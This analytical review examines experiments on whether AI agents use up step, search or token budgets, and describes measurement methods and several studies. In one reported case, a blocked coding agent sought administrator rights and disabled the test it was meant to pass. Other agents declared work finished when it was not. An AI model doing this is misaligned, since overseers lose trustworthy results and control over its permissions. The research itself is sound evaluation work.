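Smékal's experiment gives an idea of how many repeats are enough. It comprised 2,700 runs, with 15 repeats of each combination of task, description and reasoning effort. The cost of repeated runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs would be expected to cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. The spread in dollars was larger for expensive settings but nearly proportional to the average cost, which is a good reason to compare logarithms of cost.

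If *s* is that factor and the tester makes *n* runs at each limit, the standard error of the elasticity is approximately:

ln(*s*) × √(2/*n*) / ln(*L*2/*L*1)

With *s* at 1.34, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Runs at each limit | Limits of 20 and 40 | Limits of 20 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice the standard error. One run at 20 and one at 40 give a margin of about 1.2, which is too wide to distinguish an agent that ignores its limit from one that fills it. Five runs at 20 and five at 80 give a margin of about 0.26, which is narrow enough. If the agent is economical, spacing the limits further apart uses fewer resources than adding repeats, but an agent that fills its limits will use a lot in the high-limit runs.

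The factor of 1.34 comes from the cost of one model's runs on five coding tasks, so testers should calculate their own factor from the runs without a stated limit. The formula assumes that testers average the logarithms of use, which keeps one very large run from dominating the result. With several tasks, testers should calculate an elasticity for each task and then average them. An agent may fill its limit on some tasks and not on others, which the average alone would hide.

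### The same limit, left unstated

An agent that never stops on its own uses 20 calls at a limit of 20 and 80 calls at a limit of 80. Its fill ratio and elasticity are both 1, even though the number in its prompt may have had no effect.

The control for this is a set of runs in which the harness enforces the same limits and the prompt leaves them out. The tester then subtracts the elasticity in those runs from the elasticity in the runs with a stated limit. Suppose that the filler, when it doesn't know the limit, makes 12 calls and stops:

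| Agent | Limits compared | Elasticity, limit stated | Elasticity, limit unstated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 20 and 80 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Agent that never stops | 20 and 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interrupted agent | 20 and 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

Only the agent that fills its limit behaves differently when told the limit. With a limit of 80, it makes 66 calls when it knows the limit and 12 in the control, where it doesn't, so stating the limit adds 54 calls.

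Subtracting one elasticity from the other can miss a change in how runs end. For example, the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested saved their answers for the last permitted action. If an agent uses the whole limit whether or not it knows the limit, the difference in elasticity is almost zero, even if the agent answers in time only when it knows the limit. The log should therefore record whether each run ended with an answer or was cut off, and at which call.

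A further check is to state one limit and enforce a much higher one. If the prompt allows 20 calls and the harness allows 80, an agent aiming for the stated number will stop near 20, while an agent that never stops will go past it.

### A neutral sentence in place of the budget

In runs without a stated limit, the tester should replace the budget sentence with an unrelated sentence of the same length, as Nabi and colleagues did. In their experiment, the unrelated sentence alone raised the share of successful repairs by 7.2 percentage points, which they could otherwise have attributed to the budget.

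They used only one neutral sentence, which described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, and they accept that mentioning an evaluation may have affected the results. Two or three sentences on different subjects would be safer. None should contain a number that the agent could mistake for an amount of work.

This control matters most when comparing runs that state a limit with runs that don't. If two runs state limits of 20 and 80, their limit sentences differ only in the number, so any effect of merely including the sentence should largely cancel out.

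### Whether the extra use improved the result

A positive elasticity is a fault only if the extra work achieved too little to be worth doing. In another experiment from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a coding agent worked on 500 software problems. Raising its limit from 50 to 70 tool calls increased its average use from 46.0 to 53.6 calls, an elasticity of 0.45, and the share of problems it solved from 36.8 to 63.0 per cent. Most people would consider those extra calls worthwhile, but a tester who didn't measure quality might have reported them as filling.

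Some tasks can be scored pass or fail. For a research report, the tester could list the facts that a good answer must contain and count how many appear. The count also shows when an agent has made a report longer without adding anything to it.

Comparing cheap and expensive runs under a single limit is a weaker test than changing the limit. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent also went back to view and edit the same files more often. This suggests waste, but a run may be expensive because the agent made an early mistake and had to recover. Changing the limit avoids this problem because the tester decides which runs get the larger allowance.

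Small changes in quality are hard to detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating the same 500 problems ten times in each setting. In each setting, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. If success rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine passes through all 500 problems at each limit to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and about 36 to detect a 1-point one.

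Most people testing their own agent will have far less data. With 100 runs at each limit and a success rate of about 80 per cent, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is roughly 11 percentage points. A test of this size can easily show that an agent's use tripled, but it can't show that the extra work achieved nothing. The tester should decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the extra calls, and do enough runs to detect it.

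Answer quality matters even when an agent's elasticity is low. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, the agent built on Gemini-2.5-Pro had an elasticity of 0.03 between limits of 30 and 100 searches, but it answered only 12.6 per cent of its questions correctly at the higher limit. The paper attributes the agent's early stops to a belief that it had found a good enough answer or was stuck. The agent did not fill its limit, but it may have stopped too soon on many of the questions.

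## Agents given a limit on steps, searches or tool calls

The best evidence that agents use up the tool calls they are allowed comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. Other results from the same experiment are evidence against this.

They tested the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, which its developers trained to search. At each turn an agent could search, look up a keyword in the current article or submit its answer. Each counted as one action, and the harness ended the run after eight actions. An agent could make seven tool calls and then answer, or make eight and never answer. The basic prompt did not mention the budget or warn that an unanswered question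 counted as wrong.

The researchers controlled when the tool worked. It worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result on. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss the answers from a tool that later recovered, and an agent that never gave up would waste its whole budget if the tool had failed for good.

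They also recorded how the agents judged each result, separately from what the agents did next. After each result they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to call the result useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not affect the run. The models called almost every result from a failed tool useless. Most of them also recognized 77 to 98 per cent of the paragraphs that held a needed fact when they first saw them, so they were not calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B recognized only 57 per cent.

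The agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, and with no budget in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. When the researchers made the three smaller models answer at that point, the models were right 15 to 17 per cent of the time, compared with at most 7 per cent when they carried on.

### Separating evidence from the clock

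An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to the tool's failure, or it may always answer at its sixth action. If the tool fails from the start, these explanations can't be distinguished, because every action brings another useless result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same action number.

Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. In one run it judged all five useless. In the other it judged the second result useful and the three since then useless. An agent that counts failures in a row should be readier to answer in the run with five than in the run with three. An agent that goes by the clock, or by the number of actions left, will treat the two runs alike. The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

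contrast = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

A positive contrast means the agent stops because useless results have piled up, and a contrast of zero means it stops by the clock or the deadline. The contrast is negative if the agent answers more readily once it has found something useful, which can be sensible. The researchers left out each run's final action because any agent has reason to answer then. They checked the measure on simulated agents. One that always answered at its sixth action scored 0, and one that answered after five useless results in a row scored +0.38.

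| Condition | Contrast, three 7–8B models | Contrast, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Permission and the budget | −0.20 to −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 to +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Permission, the budget and a price per call | −0.19 to −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | Not run |
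| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 to +0.37 | +0.33 |

The scores with the basic prompt could reflect agents that answer once they have useful evidence, so the researchers estimated the effects of useful and useless results separately. For the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so useless results were not making these models stop.

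### When the prompt stated the budget

The prompt that stated the budget also told the agent that it could answer from memory and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When every tool call failed, the three smaller models gave most of their answers on the last permitted action, whether the limit was eight actions or sixteen.

Doubling the budget barely changed the models' success rates on these questions, which went from 9.0 to 9.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.7 to 5.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.3 to 18.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The later results were as useless as the early ones, so an agent that was weighing the evidence would have had no reason to wait until the sixteenth action to answer. When the same models checked whether claims were true, they also gave 69 to 96 per cent of their answers on the last of eight actions.

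This looks like filling, but the same models also ran at both budgets without being told either one. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question when the tool always failed.

| Model | Budget in actions | Calls, budget not stated | Calls, budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| | 16 | 7.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| | 16 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
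| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| | 16 | 15.5 | 12.0 |

When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B didn't know their budget, they made almost every call the harness permitted. Their calls doubled when the budget doubled because nothing else stopped them. Telling them the budget gave them a stopping point and lowered their use, since they saved their last action for the answer and sometimes answered sooner, so neither model was treating the limit as a target.

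Qwen2.5-7B is the real example of a model expanding its work toward the limit. When the prompt mentioned no budget, it answered about half of the questions, typically at its second action, after a single useless result. The prompt that stated the budget raised its calls by 2.9 under a limit of eight and by 6.3 under a limit of sixteen, although the tool returned nothing useful. That prompt also included the warning about unanswered questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the warning made the model delay answering.

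Limit elasticity would not have revealed this. For the three models, the elasticity between the two budgets is 0.98 to 1.05 with the budget stated and 0.86 to 0.98 without, a difference of about 0.1 at most. Stating the budget nearly doubled Qwen2.5-7B's calls at both limits, so its elasticity barely changed. A tester therefore also has to compare the amounts used with and without the budget stated.

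Qwen2.5-7B's added persistence sometimes helped. When the tool recovered after three failures, stating the budget in the prompt raised the model's success rate from 14.7 to 32.7 per cent, because the model was still searching when the good results arrived. An agent can't predict at the start whether a failing tool will recover. Even so, fifteen calls to a tool that has not returned one useful paragraph are hard to justify.

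Stating the budget helped the other models mainly by getting them to answer at all. When the tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 of 300 questions under the basic prompt and 215 with the budget stated, and Qwen3-8B went from 8 to 235. Across all six patterns of tool failure, stating a budget of eight lowered the average number of calls for every open model except Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 4.79 calls to 3.85 and answered slightly more questions correctly.

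### Other changes to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models waited for the deadline because calls carried no penalty. They added a scoring rule to the prompt that stated the budget. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each call deducted 0.05. Seven calls deducted 0.35 points, more than any of the smaller models could expect to earn from a tool that had permanently failed. In runs with such a tool, the smaller models still gave 53 to 86 per cent of their answers on the last action.

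Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with the same prompt, answering 98.5 per cent of the questions on which the tool failed throughout. Across all six patterns it succeeded on 66.3 per cent of questions, compared with 51.8 per cent on the same questions with the basic prompt. Its answers did not depend on how many useless results it had received, so it too seems to have relied on the time left. The researchers did not test it with the budget alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the price.

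Permission to answer from memory, given alone, had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing any real result.

Another version of the prompt stated the stopping rule, telling the models to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results.

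The agents might also have been losing count of useless results. To rule this out, the researchers wrote each judgement and the running count into the conversation, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three smaller models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.0 per cent over the six patterns, its best result from any single change, but it did so by answering early regardless of the evidence.

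### Larger models and reasoning

Qwen3-32B responded differently to a stated budget. With a limit of eight, stating the limit cut its calls to a failed tool from 7.6 to 4.6, and it typically answered at the sixth action. With a stated limit of sixteen, it made 6.7 calls, 46 per cent more than with the stated limit of eight, and typically answered at the seventh. Its success rate barely changed, from 33.0 to 34.7 per cent.

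That rise is some of the clearest evidence that the size of a stated number can affect an agent. With a limit of eight actions, Qwen3-32B gave only 4 per cent of its answers on the last action and answered 298 of 300 questions, so the harness rarely cut its work short. Most of the two extra calls must have come from the larger number in the prompt and the counter. The elasticity of calls with respect to the limit is about 0.54. But even when told its limit was sixteen, the model made fewer calls than it had with an undisclosed limit of eight.

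A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before each action, made Qwen3-32B more likely to stop too soon. When the tool was set to recover after two failures and no budget was stated, the model answered before getting any real result on 47 per cent of questions. Stating a budget of eight raised that share to 77 per cent, so a limit can evidently make an agent stop too early as well as continue for too long.

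The other agents ran without a stated budget. Only Claude Sonnet 5's decision to stop depended partly on the evidence. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout, although it had no instruction to give up. Search-R1 used its entire search budget on 45 per cent of such questions, even though it was trained to search.

### A stopping rule in the harness

The agents judged the results correctly but did not act on their judgements, so Zhang and colleagues had the harness do so. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search and lookup actions and prompted the agent to answer. A result judged useful reset the count to zero.

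Compared with the basic prompt, this rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gained the most. When the tool failed throughout, it answered none of the 300 questions correctly with the basic prompt and 38 per cent with the rule. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved when the tool failed, from 40 to 51 per cent, but its average gain of 2.2 points was too small to be sure of with 100 questions. A version of the rule triggered by random signals did worse than the real one, so the gain did not come merely from making agents answer sooner.

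With the rule, the number of calls also barely rose with the budget. When the budget doubled to sixteen actions, Llama-3.1-8B's calls to a failed tool rose from 5.1 to 5.2 and Qwen3-8B's from 5.1 to 5.5. Adding the stated budget to the rule did not bring the waiting back. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that filled its limit, made 4.7 calls under both budgets when it had both the rule and the stated budget, compared with 13.4 under the limit of sixteen when it had the stated budget alone. With eight actions, its average success was also higher with both (37.5 per cent) than with the stated budget alone (32.8) or the rule alone (23.7).

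Asking for a judgement after each result added three to five short queries per question. The harness could avoid most of these by looking for words of judgement in the agent's reasoning. This kept the success rate within one percentage point of the original rule's for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, but failed for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reasoning seldom included explicit judgements.

The researchers chose the threshold of five failures using practice questions in which tools recovered quickly or not at all, and it suited tools of that kind. When they made a tool recover after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0 to 19.7 per cent because it stopped the model just before the tool began to work. Anyone who copies the rule needs to choose a threshold that suits their own tool.

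### Agents with a stopping point of their own

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a search agent built on Gemini-2.5-Pro made about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100. The agent apparently did not know the limit, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a stated one. It does show that some agents stop well short of an enforced limit without help. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B did not stop well short of theirs when their tool failed.

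The same researchers then built a budget tracker that shows the agent, after every tool result, how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. The prompt also advises that with at least 70 per cent of the budget left, the agent should send three to five queries at once and open up to two or three pages. With 10 to 30 per cent left, it should send one query and open at most one page. The agent therefore receives both a count and a recommendation to search broadly while plenty of budget remains.

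With a limit of 10 searches, the tracker raised the agent's average from 7.87 searches to 8.48, and from 0.60 pages opened to 1.09. Accuracy rose from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent, and the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The paper emphasizes a different comparison, in which the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100 while making 40 per cent fewer searches. Because that comparison changes the limit as well as the tracker, only the comparison at equal limits isolates the tracker's effect.

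A customer service test is more informative about whether agents expand their work to fill a limit, because it varied a limit that the agents could see. An agent built on Gemini-2.5-Flash handled 114 simulated retail tasks with a limit on its total tool calls.

| Limit | Calls without tracker | Calls with tracker | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
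| 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% | 63.2% |

The agent with the tracker made more calls when the limit was higher, with an elasticity of 0.15 between limits of 10 and 50, compared with 0.03 for the agent without the tracker. But it used only 14 per cent of the 50-call limit, and its success rose along with its calls. An agent that treated 50 calls as the expected amount of work would have used far more.

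In coding, the tracker barely changed the number of calls the agent made. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent averaged 45.7 calls and solved 55.4 per cent of problems with the tracker, compared with 46.0 calls and 36.8 per cent without it. With a limit of 70, it averaged 55.1 calls and solved 70.0 per cent with the tracker, compared with 53.6 calls and 63.0 per cent without it. Both limits were tight for the work, so the increase in calls from one to the other is weak evidence that the agent treated the limit as a target. The agent solved more problems with a similar number of calls when it had the tracker, which suggests that it planned better when it could see how many calls remained.

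The researchers also built a system that deliberately treats the limit as a quota. When the agent proposes an answer, the system checks it and, if budget remains, starts another attempt. A model then picks the best of the checked answers. With a limit of 100 searches on the same web-search questions, this system averaged 87.3 searches and answered 24.6 per cent of questions correctly. When it stopped at its first verified answer, it got 18.7 per cent right, so the further attempts improved accuracy. Each question cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as with the plain agent, which got 12.6 per cent right.

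### What an exhausted limit shows

Most agents in use have a single limit, and the logs show only that some runs reached it. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient to get care. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays for a walker, obtain a prescription and place the order. The harness limited each run to 150 actions, and the prompt showed both the limit and the number of actions remaining.

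The models differed widely in how much of the 150-action limit they used. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54 per cent of its runs, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 33 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Since the models were shown the same limit, this variation suggests that the number alone does not cause agents to use all the actions they are allowed.

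Inkling usually seems to have run out of actions before finishing the case, rather than doing surplus work afterwards. It used every action in about 76 of its 141 runs but reached all the required outcomes in only about 11, so at least 65 of those 76 runs ended with the case unfinished. It may have needed more than 150 actions, or it may have been repeating steps that led nowhere. Muse Spark completed about half of its runs, so the same calculation can't show whether it had finished the case when it ran out of actions. But when the researchers gave Muse Spark a route known to work, the share of runs that reached the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent, which suggests that it had been struggling to find a route itself.

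Across all the models, the runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule averaged 56 steps, little more than a third of the limit. Most of the 1,053 incomplete runs also ended before the limit, 744 of them because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Another 219 reached the limit. Vasudevan and colleagues used only one limit, so their results can't show whether agents would have done less work under a limit of 75.

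If agents reach a limit only when they are stuck, that suggests overworking more than filling the limit. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this directly by giving coding agents 102 repair tasks. Some versions of the tasks had a fault that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. The harness allowed 80 steps, but the main text doesn't say whether the agents knew this.

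When the task was normal or the fault was temporary, 98.5 per cent of runs finished within 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the fault, the agents typically had enough evidence to recognize this by about the seventh or eighth step, but they made another 39 tool calls on average. In 34.0 per cent of these runs, the agent continued until the harness stopped it, at 80 steps or after three replies in a row without a tool call. One agent, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, learned within five steps that it could not edit a folder, then used the rest of its budget retrying, seeking administrator rights and disabling the test it was supposed to pass.

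The rates varied by model here too. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in more than 73 per cent of runs, the two Qwen3-Coder models in fewer than 1 per cent, and the two GPT-5.6 models in none.

Chen and colleagues then kept the 80-step limit but changed how agents could end a run. They added a tool for handing the problem to a person and told agents to use it for faults they couldn't fix. The share of runs that ended at the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the calls made after there was sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Since the limit stayed the same, its size cannot explain the difference. Agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, but many did not. Most of the runs that reached the limit came from agents that did not treat stopping with the job undone as acceptable.

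Qwen3-Coder-30B needed a stronger prompt to stop. It used the new tool in only 19.7 per cent of blocked runs, and usually submitted unverified work instead. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers set up the harness to detect combinations of errors that suggested a run was blocked, and to remind the agent to review what it could still do. With this reminder, the agent asked for help in 42.5 per cent of blocked runs, up from 16.3 per cent. When the harness then removed the fault, the agent could finish the repair, and its success rate on these tasks rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

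Making it easier to stop also led some agents to stop too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent handed over the problem without writing any code, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent.

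## Coding agents given a budget in tokens or money

An agent with a limit of 80 steps can keep track by counting its turns. A budget in tokens or dollars is harder to track. One step may use a few hundred tokens, and the next may use ten thousand if the agent opens a long file. The agent also doesn't see the total unless the harness reports it.

The total also depends on what the harness counts. Anthropic's guide to its task budgets gives the example of an agent that checks a code repository for security problems in three requests. The agent writes 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results, which uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. But the model rereads the conversation at every request, so a harness that counted everything read and written would count about 35,800 tokens for the same run. A budget in money is even harder to track, because providers charge different prices for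 text the model writes, reads for the first time and rereads.

### A budget that nothing enforced

Nabi and colleagues describe their experiment as the first randomized, placebo-controlled test of how a token budget affects a coding agent. They did 5,835 runs on two open models, Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters and a smaller Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Each task was a short Python program with a fault. At every turn, the model wrote a complete corrected program, and the harness tested it and reported only how many tests it had passed. A run could last up to ten turns.

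The main comparison used the larger model on 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a public collection, with four runs per task in each condition. The researchers estimated from trial runs that one attempt would use 766 tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. They set the budget at twice that, 1,532 tokens.

| Condition | Runs with a working repair | Average tokens per run | Tokens per working repair |
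|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget stated, not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The most direct evidence on whether agents fill a budget comes from the condition in which the budget was stated but not enforced. The agent was given a budget of 1,532 tokens and used six times that on average, only 8 per cent less than with no budget at all. It therefore treated the number as neither a target nor a limit, since either would have kept its use to about 1,532 tokens or fewer.

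However, hardly any run used close to the average number of tokens, because the 121 runs that continued to the hidden ceiling of 40,000 raised the average. If each of those used between 36,000 and 40,000 tokens, the other 423 averaged between 500 and 1,600. Most runs therefore probably stayed within or near the stated budget, and the rest used more than twenty times that amount.

The 8 per cent saving doesn't seem to come from agents trying to use fewer tokens either. When the budget was stated, there were 16 more working repairs and 15 fewer runs that reached the ceiling. Those 15 runs, at nearly 40,000 tokens each, are enough to account for the whole saving. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any added sentence would have had a similar effect, although they tested an unrelated sentence only with the cap in force.

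These counts also show a weakness in the experiment as a test of filling. Without a budget, 144 runs failed and 136 reached the ceiling. With the budget stated, 128 failed and 121 reached it. Nearly every failing run continued until the harness stopped it, and a run evidently ended once its program passed the tests. The agent therefore could not find the answer early and keep working because it had tokens left, as the agent with the question about the bridge did. The experiment shows that a stated budget did not restrain a failing agent, but it provides much less evidence about what an agent would do with tokens left over after succeeding.

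### What enforcement cost, and what telling the agent added

The 20-point drop in working repairs under the enforced budget has a 95 per cent interval of 15.4 to 25.0 points. Enforcement also cut the tokens spent per working repair to about a twelfth, mainly because the harness stopped hopeless runs early. On 18 programs from a second collection, QuixBugs, the success rate rose with the cap, from 63.0 per cent with enough tokens for one attempt to 70.8 per cent with enough for two and 82.4 per cent with enough for four.

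The researchers had expected an agent that knew about the cap to do at least as well as one that didn't, and to waste less. The informed agent produced 2.8 points fewer working repairs than the agent that saw the unrelated sentence. The interval ran from 6.2 points fewer to 0.7 points more, well within the 10-point difference the researchers had set in advance as the smallest that would matter. Average use was 609 tokens with the budget stated and 602 with the unrelated sentence, so knowing the budget did not noticeably increase the agent's token use.

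Stating the enforced budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but adding an unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The 4.4-point gain is therefore not good evidence that telling the agent its budget helps.

In an early test on QuixBugs, telling the agent its budget appeared to help by 7.4 points under the tightest cap. Nabi and colleagues repeated the comparison on HumanEvalFix with 408 runs per condition, and the agent that knew its budget did 4.2 points worse. They also tried showing a countdown of the remaining tokens after every turn. The agent produced working repairs in 58.0 per cent of runs with the countdown and 58.7 per cent with a neutral line instead. Three other wordings, including an instruction to plan within the budget and a warning that exceeding it would end the run, gave between 54.3 and 58.7 per cent. With 138 runs for each of these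 variants, they could have detected only a fairly large effect.

Repairing one short function gives an agent little to explore, so it has little to plan. The researchers also quantized the models, storing their parameters at reduced precision so that they would run on ordinary processors. The smaller model repaired 11.1 per cent of its programs without a cap and none with one, so its results don't show whether telling it about the cap mattered. Nabi and colleagues accept that stronger commercial models might respond differently, and that the 40,000-token ceiling probably makes enforcement look less harmful than it is.

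### A live counter on larger tasks

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports experiments with a stronger model on bigger jobs. Ramp sells spending-control tools to businesses, and the article concludes that companies need such control over AI agents. The article is not peer-reviewed and gives figures for only some of its results.

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Its only tool was a command line, and it had a budget of 50,000 tokens. A counter in the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that if the agent went over budget, the harness would stop it and the task would count as failed.

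No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from models of several families. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and saw no change. Ramp also added a tool for requesting a larger budget. The agent never used it in over 5,000 turns, although running out of budget meant failing the task.

An agent can take account of a number without mentioning it, so the silence alone proves little. Ramp also says that success rates, average spending and the number of turns did not change meaningfully with the counter. That is better evidence, but Ramp publishes no figures for it. The experiment used a single budget, so its results can't be used to calculate a limit elasticity. Ramp also chose a budget low enough to force decisions about extra spending, and an agent that needs its whole budget has no surplus to use up. The experiment is more useful as evidence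 that a visible counter didn't make the agent economize.

Next, Ramp made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. When the decision tool continued by default, the agent continued 97 per cent of the time. When the prompt presented continuing and stopping as equal options, the figure fell to 79 per cent. The agent gave coherent reasons either way, but according to Ramp, these depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the state of the code.

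A high rate of continuing may be reasonable, since the agent was told to finish the task and stopping guaranteed that it would not. The 18-point drop is more troubling, because the wording of the question doesn't affect whether the code is nearly finished.

### A separate model to approve the spending

Ramp then gave the decision to a second model, which it calls a controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the harness paused it and sent the controller the task and a snapshot of the work, including the files changed, the tests run and the tokens used. The harness did not send the coding agent's assessment of its own progress.

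Ramp scored the controller 1 for approving a run that went on to succeed, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for refusing. The expected score for approving equals the run's probability of success, so the controller should approve when that probability is above ½. Half of the 100 paused runs in the test set would have succeeded with more tokens, so a controller that always approved, always refused or guessed would be right about half the time.

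| Controller | Snapshot only | General success rate added | Correct advice added | Wrong advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 52% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 56% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 62% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 61% | 90% | 34% |

With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat guessing with only the snapshot. Telling the controllers that about half of such runs succeed made little difference, as expected, because approving and refusing have equal expected scores at that rate. When Ramp supplied the correct probability *p* for each run, all six controllers chose correctly every time. They could apply the rule, but most could not estimate *p* from the state of the work.

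A short recommendation from an imaginary colleague affected most of the controllers more than the evidence did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 refused a run that would have succeeded, explaining that the odds were even and the colleague had advised refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected, partly because, according to Ramp, it rarely refused a run, whatever the advice was.

Ramp's accuracy figures show that, with the snapshot alone, the six controllers had trouble telling good runs from bad ones. GPT-5.4 approved 58 per cent of the runs it should have approved and refused 40 per cent of those it should have refused, so it approved 59 per cent of all runs. The same calculation gives between 53 and 56 per cent for the other five. These figures don't support Ramp's statement that four of the six approved in almost every case.

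The threshold of ½ also depends on the scoring. If finishing a repair is worth $50 to a company and the extra tokens cost $2, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 4 per cent. An agent that continues 97 per cent of the time could then well be making better decisions than a controller that refuses nearly half of the runs. Ramp argues that spending should be controlled from outside the agent. That argument would be stronger if a separate model had judged the work much more accurately than chance. Ramp also does not report how accurate the coding agent's own decisions were on the same 100 runs.

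### How well agents predict their own use

To spread its work over a token budget, an agent would need some idea of how many tokens the work will take. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict this for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent had to estimate its token use stage by stage, without attempting the repair. It could inspect the code and run commands first, and its prompt included a worked example of an estimate.

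The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of output tokens, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between problems. Predictions for input tokens were generally worse, and every model tended to guess too low. Even when actual input use reached millions of tokens, the predictions stayed within a narrow, much lower range.

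Most of the tokens in these runs come from the agent rereading its earlier work. In an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading stored context was the largest part of both the token count and the bill at every stage of a repair. The cost of an action therefore depends on how many turns follow it, and an agent that considers only what it has left to write will badly underestimate its remaining costs.

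Some of the error is unavoidable because repeated runs of the same problem differ too much in cost for any single estimate to be right. The problems that used the most tokens also varied the most from run to run. Predicting the cost can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a repair as on making it, whereas GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 per cent as much.

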